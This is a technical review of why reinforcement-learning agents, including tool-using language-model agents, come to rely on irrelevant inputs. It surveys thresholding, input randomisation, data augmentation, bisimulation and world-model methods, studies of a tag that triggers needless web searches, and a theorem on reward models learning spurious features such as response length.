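|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10 | 806 | 918 | 1,723 | 9 |
| HalfCheetah | 20 | 773 | 669 | 1,214 | 8 |
| Hopper | 10 | 241 | 205 | 1,187 | 1,011 |
| Hopper | 20 | 148 | 63 | 1,007 | 1,015 |
| Walker2d | 10 | 385 | 364 | 940 | 967 |
| Walker2d | 20 | 241 | 34 | 675 | 960 |

Hard thresholding beat the unprotected version every time. The L1 penalty helped in only two of the nine combinations that Gao and colleagues tried. They subtracted the penalty from each episode's score and estimated the gradient from noisy samples. This method doesn't produce exact zeros, so the result is weak evidence against L1 penalties in general.

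The comparison with ANF is harder to interpret. SAC with ANF did better than hard thresholding in three of the six rows above, after 1 million steps instead of 10 million, although Gao and colleagues conclude that hard thresholding consistently outperforms the reinforcement learning methods. On HalfCheetah, SAC with ANF did well at first, but then its performance collapsed. It had excelled on HalfCheetah in the paper that introduced ANF, where the rewards were intact.

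The share of weights to keep also has to suit the task. Hopper has 11 useful inputs and three actions, so a linear policy has 33 useful weights. With 10 noise inputs per useful one, the policy has 363 weights, and keeping 10% leaves 36, close to the 33 that are useful. Nobody would know to choose 10% without knowing how many inputs were useless. Gao and colleagues found that the best share also differed between Atari games. Their proof that the method converges doesn't guarantee that the remaining weights belong to useful inputs.

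A weight that hard thresholding has set to zero is also hard to restore, because a single update must make it large enough to avoid being set to zero again. ANF, by contrast, trains a new connection for 1,000 steps before it can remove it.

### Removing inputs by hand

If an engineer knows which inputs are irrelevant, she should delete them before training. The oracle agents in these experiments were trained this way, and on reacher_hard with 50 distractors, deletion turned almost complete failure into success. Deletion also guarantees that no value of a deleted input can affect the policy, which gates and ANF can't guarantee.

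She can also choose the inputs by hand, using CBM's rule. She starts with the quantities in the reward function, adds whatever affects them, and repeats this until there is nothing new to add. This works well for a machine with a few dozen labelled sensors and one fixed job. She can then remove the doubtful inputs one at a time, in case two are duplicates, and retrain after each removal to see whether the return falls.

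A designer with hundreds of unlabelled inputs can use IBD to draft a list of those to keep, but she would need to correct it. She would put back any input that the agent can't change but the reward depends on, such as the position of a target, and remove any that the agent changes but the reward doesn't depend on, such as the robot's shadow. If she isn't sure about an input, the reacher_hard results favour keeping it, unless somebody else can control it.

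Deleting an input works poorly when the input matters some of the time. In Gleave and colleagues' game, hiding the opponent's position from the runner protected the runner from the fallen adversary but left it much weaker against a normal blocker. Camera images pose the same problem because the pixels that matter change from one image to the next. The inputs that matter also change for a household robot that makes pancakes in the morning and cleans the floor in the afternoon.

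## Can training make a policy ignore inputs that stay in place?

When an engineer can't delete an irrelevant input, such as the background of a camera image, she can train the policy to ignore it. The simplest way is to vary the input so widely during training that relying on it lowers the policy's reward. She can also penalise the policy for reacting to the input, or train an encoder, a network that compresses the observation before it reaches the policy, to leave the input out.

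### Randomising the input

In the regression example from the second section, the target is mx + c and the model is w0 + w1x + w2d, where d is irrelevant. Suppose a researcher draws a new d at every step, independently of x and with an average of zero. The model's error is

(w0 − c) + (w1 − m)x + w2d

The average gradient for w2 is the average of this error times d. The first two terms contribute nothing, because d is independent of x and averages zero. Only the third remains, so

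w2 ← (1 − η · E[d²]) w2

Now that d varies, the weight shrinks towards zero whatever the other weights are, which didn't happen when d was constant, however long training ran. If d is uniform between −3 and 3, E[d²] is 3, so with a step size of 0.01 the weight halves about every 23 steps.

Randomising an input in only some episodes is much less effective than randomising it in all of them. If the researcher randomises the steam on the kitchen window in one episode in 20, and it matches the water's temperature exactly in the rest, the correlation between steam and temperature is 0.95. As calculated earlier, the weight on the steam then grows large before fading slowly.

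Randomising two inputs together can leave weights that training never removes. If two lamps always have the same random brightness, their weights receive the same gradient. Training drives the sum of the weights to zero but never changes the difference, so weights that start at 0.3 and −0.1 end at 0.2 and −0.2. Their effects cancel as long as the lamps match. If one lamp's brightness is later 3 and the other's is −3, the prediction is off by 1.2.

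Randomising an input over a narrow range only slows a linear model's learning, but it can leave a deep network's mistake uncorrected, as it did with the earlier ReLU policy. *A Study on Enhancing the Generalization Ability of Visuomotor Policies* (2025) reports a similar problem with robot simulators, many of which fix the camera positions in advance or move them only slightly. Lim and Soh's human, who roams more widely, is an example of broader randomisation.

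Full randomisation can make the task harder to learn. In *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*, Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play CartPole from images and changed the background colour at the start of each episode. An agent trained on an eighth of all colours learned more slowly than one trained on plain white, and an agent trained on half of all colours also performed worse. The latter's returns varied widely from colour to colour, and its hidden layers represented the same cart and pole differently on different backgrounds, so it had apparently learned different policies for different colours. A linear model can't do that because its weight for d is the same in every situation.

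In a car-racing game, an agent trained with PPO on every possible background colour failed to learn. Randomisation also requires knowing which input is irrelevant and being able to change it without changing the task. Developers can do this easily in a simulator, but they can't randomise the weather around a real car.

### Penalising the response

Slaoui and colleagues' own method keeps one background for the episodes and shows the network altered copies of each observation. In this report's notation, x is the relevant input, u the actual background and u′ a random one:

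loss = reinforcement learning loss + λ × average of ‖f(x, u) − f(x, u′)‖²

Here f is the output of the last hidden layer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The altered copies need no rewards or extra episodes, because the penalty only compares the network's responses to the original input and its altered copy.

The toy policy σ(4x + wd) shows how strong such a penalty can be. With w = 1 and d between −0.1 and 0.1, training on the reward alone took about 1.2 million updates to halve w. Suppose the researcher also penalises changes in the score 4x + wd when d is replaced by d′, drawn uniformly between −8 and 8. The penalty is λw² times the average of (d − d′)², which is about 21. With λ at 0.1 and a step size of 0.01, w halves about every 16 updates. The penalty works faster because the researcher can choose values of d′ that never occurred in training, and because it acts on the score,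 which still responds to d when the probabilities hardly do.

On CartPole, Slaoui and colleagues' penalised agent learned about as fast as the ordinary one and earned consistently high returns across the colours. In the racing game, it learned the task and coped with new backgrounds. Weight decay didn't help with new backgrounds, and dropout, which switches off random units in training, helped only a little. The comparisons are direct, with ten runs per agent on CartPole and five in the racing game, but both games are simple and only the colour changed.

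They also prove a limit on the damage that remains. Let K be the largest change in the policy's action probabilities, measured by total variation distance, per unit of change in the image. The expected returns on two backgrounds that differ by at most δ then differ by at most

2 · r_max · K · δ / (1 − γ)²

where r_max is the largest possible reward. The guarantee is loose. With γ = 0.99 and Kδ = 0.001, the returns could still differ by 20 times r_max, a fifth of the highest possible discounted return.

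The designer has to know which input to change, what values it might take later, and that none of those values should change the action. If she mistakenly includes the colour of a traffic light, the penalty trains the car to ignore it. Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of flipping an image, which swaps the correct left and right actions.

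### Altering whole images

Outside a simulator, the designer usually can't produce the same scene with a different background, but she can alter the image itself, which researchers call data augmentation. Common methods include shifting the picture by a few pixels, blending it with an unrelated photograph, or passing it through a layer of random weights that changes its colours and textures.

Simply feeding altered images to PPO causes a problem. PPO weights each recorded action by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. If the new policy reads the altered image but the old one read the original, this ratio can be far from 1 before the policy has changed at all. Raileanu and colleagues therefore keep the original images in PPO's objective J_PPO and use the altered image s̃ only in two penalties:

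J = J_PPO − α · [ KL(π(·|s) ‖ π(·|s̃)) + (V(s) − V(s̃))² ]

KL measures how much two probability distributions differ, V is the critic's estimate, and α sets the strength of both penalties. The agents trained on 200 levels of each game in Procgen, a set of 16 video games with automatically generated levels, and then played new levels. With the best alteration for each game, the average test score was 138% of ordinary PPO's for agents trained with the penalties and 131% for agents trained without them. That gap is smaller than the standard deviation of about 10 points.

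The choice of alteration mattered much more. The penalised agent reached only 103% when the researchers chose the alteration at random, but 140% when a procedure favoured whichever alteration had recently produced the best returns. A designer with a reasonable list therefore doesn't have to pick the best alteration. New Procgen levels also have new layouts, so these scores don't measure resistance to irrelevant inputs alone.

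More recent tests keep the task fixed and change only its appearance. In *VIGOR*, Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) trained agents in plain scenes and tested them under seven kinds of visual change, such as new backgrounds, lighting and camera positions. The agents plan with a world model, a network that predicts the result of each action. An unfamiliar background can distort the encoding of the current image, and the error then grows with every predicted step.

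VIGOR shifts every training image slightly and blends half of them with unrelated pictures. The world model has to predict the encoding of the unblended next frame from either kind of image. A second penalty keeps the encodings of a frame's blended and unblended versions close together. The table shows average returns over all the visual changes. DrQ-v2 and SVEA are augmentation methods without a world model. SVEA alters the images the critic uses to make its estimates but not those used to compute its training targets. SRM is a newer augmentation method, and TD-MPC2 is the agent VIGOR builds on.

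| Agent | Six control tasks | Four robot-arm tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 599 | 40 |
| DrQ-v2 | 626 | 41 |
| SVEA | 726 | 83 |
| SRM | 752 | 92 |
| VIGOR | 778 | 132 |

VIGOR beats SRM by a little on the control tasks and by a lot on the robot-arm tasks. But the middle half of its robot-arm results averaged only 59, so a minority of good results raised the overall average. Too much augmentation can also lower scores. When Park and colleagues applied the strong alteration to every image, the agent earned only 48% of VIGOR's score on the control tasks.

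Rankings also depend on the test. *Dream to Generalize* (2025) introduced another world-model agent, Dr. G, and reported that it beat every rival on complex video backgrounds. In Park and colleagues' broader test, Dr. G scored 624 on the control tasks, about the same as DrQ-v2. All these methods rely on training alterations that cover the changes the agent meets later without hiding anything it needs. Blending a photograph over images of a robot's workspace may train the robot to ignore backgrounds, but it may also obscure a small screw that the robot has to pick up.

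### Treating equivalent states alike

Bisimulation avoids naming the irrelevant inputs. It defines a distance between states by what follows from them, so that two very different images can be at distance zero. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, use this definition, with c between 0 and 1:

d(s₁, s₂) = max over a of [ (1 − c) · |r(s₁, a) − r(s₂, a)| + c · W(P(·|s₁, a), P(·|s₂, a)) ]

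The first term compares immediate rewards, and the second compares the distributions of next states. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. W uses d itself as the distance between states, so differences that affect only later rewards still count.

Suppose the pan is hot in one state and cold in another, and neither state gives a reward. The hot pan leads to a cooked pancake, with a reward of 1, and the cold pan leads to a raw one, with a reward of 0. The episode then ends. With c = 0.5, the two outcomes are 0.5 apart, so the two earlier states are 0.25 apart.

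Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, prove that states differing only in irrelevant noise are at distance zero. The proof starts with every distance at zero and applies the formula repeatedly, which converges to the true distances. If all pairs of states with the same x_rel are at distance zero after one round, they are still at distance zero after the next. Two such states have equal rewards, so the first term is zero. Their next values of x_rel have the same distribution, so each possible next state of one can be matched with a next state of the other that has the same x_rel. Every matched pair is at distance zero, so W is zero too.

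Luo and colleagues assume that the noise evolves independently of the agent. The same matching also works for the robot's shadow, which the agent controls, because only x_rel has to match. Unlike the selection by controllability in the previous section, bisimulation can therefore discard distractors that the agent controls and keep a traffic light that it doesn't.

Zhang and colleagues turned the definition into a training method, deep bisimulation for control (DBC). It takes random pairs of recorded steps, i and j, and encodes their observations as lists of numbers, z_i and z_j. A learned model predicts the distribution of each next encoding. The encoder then changes to reduce

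( ‖z_i − z_j‖₁ − |r_i − r_j| − γW₂ )²

where ‖z_i − z_j‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences and W₂ is a version of W that is easy to compute for normal distributions. If two observations differ only in the radio static and the agent acts the same way in both, the target distance is zero, so training moves their encodings together. The policy reads only the encoding, so it can't depend on information that the encoder has removed.

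### Where bisimulation goes wrong

The guarantee fails for DBC because its loss uses the actions the agent took, not the maximum over all actions. Suppose two actions have the same long-term value, but one gives its reward sooner. If the robot takes the first when the radio is on and the second when it is off, the immediate rewards differ, so the loss trains the encoder to keep the radio's state. This lets the policy continue to depend on the radio. Luo and colleagues show that this can happen even under an optimal policy.

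Sparse rewards cause the opposite problem. If every recorded reward is zero, the encoder can reduce the loss to zero by giving all observations the same encoding, which discards the useful inputs too. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) tested a CartPole task that gave a reward only when the pole stayed within 1% of the usual range of angles. With distractors added, ordinary SAC failed. The paper's modified bisimulation method solved the task, but it also gave the agent extra rewards for exploring. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) replaces differences in reward with differences in predicted reward, and proves that errors in the predictions keep the distances from collapsing, although the encoder can't learn which states matter from random errors alone.

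Correlations that hold throughout the recorded data also remain a problem. If steam and water temperature always rise together, the encoder can use either one and produce the same distances. If the background never changes, no recorded pair shows that it is irrelevant. When Luo and colleagues trained agents with one still picture as the background and tested them with another, every method performed poorly.

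They also ran the broadest direct comparison, testing five bisimulation-style methods on 20 tasks whose inputs are lists of numbers and 14 whose inputs are images. DBC consistently did worst. Plain SAC was competitive, and so was DeepMDP, which adds the prediction of rewards and next encodings to SAC but no distance loss. The table shows returns on four of the tasks with lists of numbers, with layer normalisation, which rescales the encoding, added to every method. SimSR was the best bisimulation-style method on tasks with lists of numbers.

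| Task | SAC | DeepMDP | DBC | SimSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walker_run | 535 | 776 | 343 | 762 |
| quadruped_run | 484 | 891 | 291 | 833 |
| finger_turn_hard | 496 | 926 | 96 | 917 |
| hopper_hop | 12 | 195 | 6 | 207 |

To test whether the encoders removed noise, Luo and colleagues compared two average distances between encodings: one for observations with the same task state but different noise, and one for observations chosen at random. If the first is 1 and the second is 9, the score is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1), or 0.8 out of a possible 1. Adding a distance loss to an encoder that already predicted its own next encoding generally didn't raise this score. So most of the benefit in these experiments came from prediction and normalisation, not from bisimulation distances.

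### The 2026 variational version

Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, keep the idea of equivalent states but drop the distances. Their method, VIBES, trains an encoder and a world model to maximise the sum over time of

log p(z_t | z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) − log q(z_t | full history) + log p(r_t | z_t, a_t)

The last term favors encodings that predict the reward. The first two compare the next encoding's density under a model, p, that uses only the previous encoding and action with its density under a second network, q, that uses everything the agent has observed. If p gives the next encoding a density of 0.2 and q gives it 0.8, the two terms add up to log(0.2/0.8), or −1.39. This gap means the previous encoding lacked something useful, so training pushes the encoder to include it.

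Freed and colleagues prove that if perfect prediction is possible and the data cover every history and action, the best encoder groups together only equivalent histories. But an encoder that keeps all the information in a history also predicts perfectly, so VIBES limits the encoding's capacity. The encoding's average is a vector of length 1, and the method adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each number in the encoding. The researchers acknowledge that their theory doesn't show that this limit removes the distractors.

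VIBES was tested on the Distracting Control Suite, where videos play behind the body, its colours change and the camera moves. The scores below are averages over six tasks after 500,000 steps, with five runs and unseen videos. In the two robot-arm tasks, lifting a cube and turning a tap, each episode has one of 88 indoor scenes as a still background. HRSSM is an earlier world model from *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024), and DreamerV3 is a standard world model that learns by reconstructing the image.

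| Agent | Distracting Control Suite | Lifting a cube | Turning a tap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBC | 68 | – | – |
| DreamerV3 | 277 | 607 | 851 |
| HRSSM | 599 | 284 | 278 |
| VIBES without q | 606 | 509 | 365 |
| VIBES | 701 | 562 | 757 |

VIBES clearly did best with moving distractors. On reacher_easy, it scored 930 against HRSSM's 598. Much of that advantage may come from keeping the target's position, which affects the reward even though the agent can't change it. The second network helped, but VIBES without it still matched HRSSM. When Freed and colleagues replaced the second network with image reconstruction, the average fell to 417.

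With still backgrounds, VIBES earned no higher return than DreamerV3, though VIBES used less than a third as many weights. To compare their encodings, the researchers took each frame of the cube task and found the five frames from other episodes with the most similar encodings. In DreamerV3, 41% of these shared the frame's background, compared with 8% in VIBES and about 1% expected by chance. DreamerV3 therefore kept a lot of information about the background, yet it still earned a high return in the scenes it had trained on.

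VIBES also learned faster than DreamerV3 on a 100-link swimming robot with 401 numerical inputs. This result suggests the method doesn't need images, but Freed and colleagues don't describe adding distractors to this test.

### Limits on information

A capacity limit doesn't determine what an encoder discards. Suppose a VIBES encoding had 32 numbers. By Shannon's formula for a noisy channel, it could carry at most

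(32/2) × log₂(1 + 1/(32 × 0.01²)) ≈ 133 bits

per step. Six task variables, each precise to one part in a thousand, take about 60 bits. Identifying one of 88 backgrounds takes only 6.5, so it would easily fit as well. A limit tight enough to force the background out could also cost the encoder some precision about the task.

Other methods add a penalty of β times the number of bits the encoding carries about the observation. Useful information is worth keeping only if its benefit exceeds this penalty. An input that improves the prediction of reward by one bit, but only in 1% of states, improves it by an average of 0.01 bits per step. If the encoder records the input at every step, the penalty is β bits per step, so any β above 0.01 makes the input worth discarding. An encoder could avoid this by recording the input only when it matters, but with sparse rewards it has few examples from which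 to learn when that is.

Raileanu and colleagues included one such method, IBAC-SNI, in their Procgen comparison. On new levels it reached 103% of ordinary PPO's score, while the best alterations with the consistency penalties reached 138%. The comparison favours the alterations because the researchers chose the best one for each game, which gave the agent knowledge about the task that an information penalty doesn't provide.

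### Giving the background its own model

A world model can also store the background separately instead of discarding it. Task Informed Abstractions (2021) trains one model for the task and another for the distractors. The two models reconstruct the image together, and training discourages the distractor model from carrying information about the reward. Denoised MDPs, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022, sort information by whether the agent controls it and whether it affects the reward, and keep only what meets both conditions.

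The second rule would discard a traffic light, and *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* criticises the rule for overlooking such inputs. That paper also found Denoised MDPs inconsistent from run to run when distractors were added. In its robot-arm experiments, whose results Freed and colleagues reuse, Denoised MDPs scored 155 on lifting the cube and 71 on turning the tap, while Task Informed Abstractions scored 274 and 47. Both methods scored far below DreamerV3 in the table, so separating the background doesn't guarantee better control.

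In *CausalDreamer*, Jha, Lukas and colleagues (2026) use the same four categories but predict the reward from both controllable and uncontrollable information, so their model can keep uncontrollable information such as a traffic light. On tasks without distractors, the model's normalised score was 14% higher than that of the world model it builds on. They also report that changing the background had little effect on the groups that predict reward, which is more relevant here than the score on clean tasks.

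*CF-JEPA* (2026) needs no rewards. It separates what the agent controls from what it doesn't and uses only the first part for control. This works for background pixels and noise, but according to the paper, the method can't represent something that blocks the view of the task.

Methods that learn relevance from reward have the opposite weakness when the task changes. A robot trained to make pancakes may learn an encoding that leaves out dirt on the floor, which it needs to see when its owner asks it to clean. Freed and colleagues note that VIBES has to relearn its encoding whenever the reward changes. CausalDreamer may need less relearning because it leaves the original image encoder unchanged and learns its four groups on top of it. If the original encoding still includes the dirt, the robot would only have to learn to assign it to a group that predicts the new reward.

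## Does the same failure occur in language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning?

In small controlled experiments, language-model agents learn to depend on irrelevant text. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that became much more likely to search the web during a maths problem when a meaningless label appeared above the problem.

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and outputs a probability distribution over the next token, which is a word or part of a word. An agent built on such a model acts by producing text, such as a search query or a final answer. The model is therefore the policy network, and the observation is all the text so far.

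For a language-model agent, an irrelevant input is a phrase that can appear anywhere in the text, rather than a number in a fixed position. The network processes the phrase's tokens with the same weights it uses for those tokens in any other text. No weight is used only for that phrase, so an engineer can't isolate the phrase's influence by inspecting one weight, or remove it by cutting one connection.

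The model also starts with associations from pretraining, in which it learned to predict the next token in huge amounts of text. Unlike a small control agent, which starts with random weights, the model may already connect the word "source" with looking things up, in which case reinforcement learning only has to strengthen the connection.

### Features that are easy to detect

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of the effect of pretraining, reported in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. They used PPO to train GPT-2, a small language model, to continue film reviews. They rewarded it for positive text if the prompt had a target feature and for negative text if it did not. In one task, the target feature was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the spurious feature was the word "review" next to the rating.

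At first, every training prompt had both the target feature and the spurious feature, or neither, so the agent could earn the reward by following either one. Cruz and colleagues then tested it on prompts with only one of the features. They measured how easily GPT-2 could detect each feature by training a classifier to recognise it and calculating how many bits it took to encode the classifier and the labels, with fewer bits meaning an easier feature. The easier the target feature was to detect compared with the spurious one, the more reward the agent earned in the test.

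Cruz and colleagues also added counterexamples, training prompts with only the spurious feature. The agent needed 1% counterexamples in one task, 5% in the rating task and 50% in the task whose target was hardest to detect to earn a high reward on such prompts. But in most tasks, counterexamples didn't reliably teach the agent what to do when only the target feature was present, a combination that never appeared in training. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and the researchers left out runs in which the agent failed on prompts with neither feature.

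### A label that triggers web searches

Yang and colleagues studied a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which could search the web or run Python code. The training set had 500 factual questions from Natural Questions, where searching helps, and 500 maths problems from DeepMath, where Python helps. They attached a tag to every question of one kind and trained a separate agent for each tag.

Three of the tags were somewhat related to searching. One imitated a source label from a web index, one was the word "reference" in brackets, and one was an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. The instruction affects the format of the answer, but none of the three indicates whether the agent needs to search.

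The agents learned with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm related to PPO that needs no critic. For each question, the agent makes several attempts, eight in this case, and GRPO compares their rewards. The standard calculation is

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose two of the eight attempts are correct and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The objective in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) weights every token in an attempt by that attempt's advantage, so training makes the tokens of correct attempts more probable, including those of a search that contributed nothing. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, the question gives no training signal.

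In training, the tagged questions were always factual, so a successful search could reinforce searching in response to the tag as well as to the content of the question. The agent never saw a tagged maths problem, where searching would have been useless.

Yang and colleagues gave each trained agent the same maths problems with and without the tag. They used new problems from DeepMath and problems from GSM8K, a dataset not used in training. The control agent trained on the same questions without any tags. Search rates and accuracy are percentages, and the rises are in percentage points.

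| Tag | Test | Search rate without tag | Search rate with tag | Rise | Rise in control agent | Accuracy without tag | Accuracy with tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | DeepMath | 2.7 | 22.6 | 19.9 | −0.3 | 54.0 | 53.4 |
| Web-index label | GSM8K | 0.9 | 40.1 | 39.2 | 1.4 | 84.4 | 83.0 |
| Answer format | DeepMath | 1.7 | 23.4 | 21.7 | 1.5 | 57.4 | 48.8 |
| Answer format | GSM8K | 0.0 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 1.8 | 93.4 | 81.6 |
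| Reference tag | DeepMath | 1.8 | 9.5 | 7.7 | 1.0 | 57.8 | 56.4 |
| Reference tag | GSM8K | 1.2 | 21.3 | 20.1 | 1.4 | 89.2 | 86.4 |

Neither the control agent nor the model before training reacted much to the tags, so pretraining alone doesn't explain the needless searches. The agent learned to make them because the tags always came with factual questions during its training.

Measuring only the final score would miss most of the web-index label's effect. On GSM8K, the label raised the search rate by 39.2 points but lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points. The agent can search, ignore the results and still answer correctly, but the search still takes time and costs money.

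With the answer-format instruction, accuracy fell by 8.6 points on DeepMath and 11.8 on GSM8K. Much of the DeepMath drop may be unrelated to the learned shortcut, because the instruction also lowered the control agent's accuracy by 5.2 points. On GSM8K, the control agent scored 89.2% with or without the instruction, so the drop probably comes from training with the tag. But that drop is larger than the rise in searching, so needless searches may not be the only cause.

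Small differences in accuracy mean little here, because the same untrained model scored 58.2% on DeepMath questions without a tag in two of the comparisons and 55.0% in the third. The largest rises in searching are far too big to be noise in the test, but Yang and colleagues trained only one agent per condition, so another training run could give quite different figures.

They then varied the share of training questions with the answer-format instruction that were factual. When all of them were factual, the instruction raised the search rate on DeepMath by 21.7 points. The rise was about 12 points at 90% and 80%, and zero at 70%. Yang and colleagues suggest there is a threshold, but its position is uncertain because there was only one run at each level.

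### Testing with paired prompts

A researcher can use the same test for any suspicious phrase, even without access to the model's weights. She runs each prompt with and without the phrase and counts how often the agent takes the action in question. As in the earlier resampling test, she changes only the suspect input.

Because a language model usually samples its output, a single pair of runs, one with the phrase and one without, is weak evidence of the phrase's effect. Suppose an agent searches with probability 0.4 when the phrase is present and 0.1 when it is absent. The agent will search only in the run with the phrase in 36% of pairs, only in the run without it in 6%, and in both runs or neither in the other 58%. With 500 pairs, the estimated 30-point rise would have a standard error of about 2.6 points, small enough to distinguish the rise from chance.

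By running each version several times, the researcher can see whether opposite effects on different questions have cancelled out in the average. She should also try a similar but unfamiliar phrase, in case the agent reacts to any unexpected text. She has to record tool calls as well as answers, or she would miss most of what Yang and colleagues found.

The main limitation is that a tester can only try the phrases she thinks of. A control agent has a fixed list of inputs, but nobody can list every phrase that a language model might react to.

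### Does competence make the shortcut possible?

Yang and colleagues also attached three code-related tags to the maths problems: the header of a Python notebook cell, the first line of a Python script and the word "code" in brackets. If the failure were symmetrical, these tags would make the agent run Python on factual questions. On Natural Questions, the rate of Python calls fell by 0.3 points with the notebook header and rose by 0.7 points with the bracketed word. It rose by 5.2 points with the script line, but the same line raised the control agent's rate by 4.1 points.

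Yang and colleagues think the difference arises because a tag becomes linked to a tool only if the agent learns to use that tool well. During training, the agent's accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on maths stayed between about 45% and 50%.

Yang and colleagues swapped the tags to test whether the code tags had failed because they were a poor match for Python. Code tags on the factual questions, which the agent did learn to answer, raised the search rate on maths problems by at most 3.5 points. Search tags on the maths problems produced no meaningful increase in Python use on factual questions. They conclude that competence enables the shortcut and that the shortcut is stronger when the tag's meaning matches the tool.

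A large effect appeared only when the agent learned the task and the tag matched the tool, so both might be necessary, an explanation that fits the data equally well. With only two tasks, it is also impossible to separate the effect of competence from the effects of other differences between searching for facts and running code.

The shortcut may depend on how much the agent improves during training rather than on how competent it is. The agent's accuracy started at about 45% on both tasks, but it improved more on one than on the other. Credit sharing predicts that improvement matters, because a tag can only share in the credit for a tool while the reward is making that tool more probable. A researcher could test this by starting with an agent that already uses both tools well. Training with tags should still create the shortcut if competence matters, but should create little or none if improvement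 matters. Until someone runs this test, the warning that more capable agents may be more vulnerable remains a hypothesis.

### A penalty for needless tool calls

The reward in these experiments depended only on the final answer, so a needless search cost the agent nothing if the answer was correct. Yang and colleagues added a second language model, GPT-5 Nano, as a judge. For each tool call, the judge reads the question, the name of the tool and what the agent sent to it. It then decides whether a competent model could have answered correctly without the tool. The new reward is

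total reward = 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0, minus 0.5 for each needless call

A correct answer with one needless search therefore earns 0.5, and with two it earns nothing.

With this reward, the agents searched on at most 0.3% of the maths tests, with or without the tag. Their accuracy with the tag was 55% to 59% on DeepMath and about 92% on GSM8K, similar to or better than the control agent's in most cases.

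This doesn't show that the agents stopped depending on the tag. Tagged maths problems were still absent from training, so the penalty could not act on them directly. It may have worked by making the agents search less in general, including on factual questions that the judge classed as ones a good model could answer from memory. Yang and colleagues report these agents' results only on maths, where an agent that never searched would look just as good, even though it would do badly on questions that need a search.

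Two papers use the word "spurious" for problems that have little to do with irrelevant inputs. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) describes a flaw in GRPO's advantage calculation that can encourage guessing. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, "spurious rewards" are rewards that are random or deliberately incorrect.

### Why more preference data may not help

Yang and colleagues trained on only 1,000 questions, but more data might not have prevented the failure. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) prove in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* that, in a simplified model of another common kind of training, more data of the same kind generally isn't enough.

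Preference training uses pairs of responses and a record of which one people preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict these choices, and the language model then learns by reinforcement learning to get high scores from it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs directly, without trial and error. The theorem is about the kind of loss that both DPO and the usual reward model minimise. It doesn't cover GRPO with a reward for correct answers.

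The spurious feature in this setting is often a property of the response, such as its length, rather than a phrase in the prompt, but the response is still an input to the reward model. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* gives wordiness, an agreeable tone and sycophancy as examples of features that reward models exploit. The failure to ignore a useless input occurs first in the reward model. Once that model scores long responses higher, length affects the language model's reward and is no longer irrelevant to the language model.

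The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- The model scores a response by a weighted sum of fixed features, and training changes only the weights.
- Some features are causal, meaning that they determine a response's true quality. The rest are spurious, and changing them alone would not change people's preferences.
- The differences between the scores of the two responses stay small, so a straight line approximates the sigmoid well.
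- No feature difference is an exact linear combination of the others.

Let Δ be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one, and let w be the change in the weights since the start of training. The loss for a pair is −log σ(β w·Δ), where β is a constant that controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. Setting the average gradient to zero gives

Σw = (2/β)μ

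where μ is the average of Δ and Σ is the matrix of average products of its components. With one causal feature, quality q, and one spurious feature, length l, the weight on length is

w_l = (2/β) × (Σ_qq μ_l − Σ_ql μ_q) / (Σ_qq Σ_ll − Σ_ql²)

Suppose β is 1, the squared differences in quality and length both average 1, and the product of the two differences averages 0.8. If preferred responses are on average 0.1 better and 0.1 longer, quality and length both get a weight of 0.11. The formula contains only averages over all possible pairs, so more pairs from the same source would make the estimates of these averages more precise but wouldn't change the weights it gives.

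Moya and colleagues prove that the spurious weights are generally nonzero if preferred responses differ on average from rejected ones in the spurious features, or if spurious and causal differences are correlated. They describe the exceptions, where the terms in the formula cancel exactly, as a set of measure zero.

That exception is important because it can arise when people judge by quality alone. In the example, the weight on length is zero if preferred responses are 0.08 longer. If people judge only by quality and each unit of extra quality comes with 0.8 units of extra length on average, preferred responses that are 0.1 better will be 0.08 longer, and the terms cancel. The cancellation is also exact without the straight-line approximation if the probability of preferring a response is σ of a multiple of its advantage in quality. With unlimited data, ordinary logistic regression then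 recovers a weight of zero on length.

The formula gives length some weight only if length helps a linear model predict the winner after quality has been taken into account. It therefore doesn't guarantee the claim, made in a reply to the forum post about the paper, *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, that the model will put weight on how good a response looks even if the preference data perfectly match how good it is. Length could help the prediction because annotators like long responses or because length and quality have a curved relationship. Both seem likely in real data, so the danger the theorem describes is plausible but not inevitable.

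To measure the harm from spurious weights, Moya and colleagues trained a small neural network and then reversed the correlation. Its accuracy stayed at about 25% as they increased the training data from 2,000 pairs to 128,000.

### Training on ties

Their remedy is tie training. A researcher collects pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in their spurious features, randomly labels one response in each pair as the winner, and adds the pairs to the ordinary data. The loss function stays the same.

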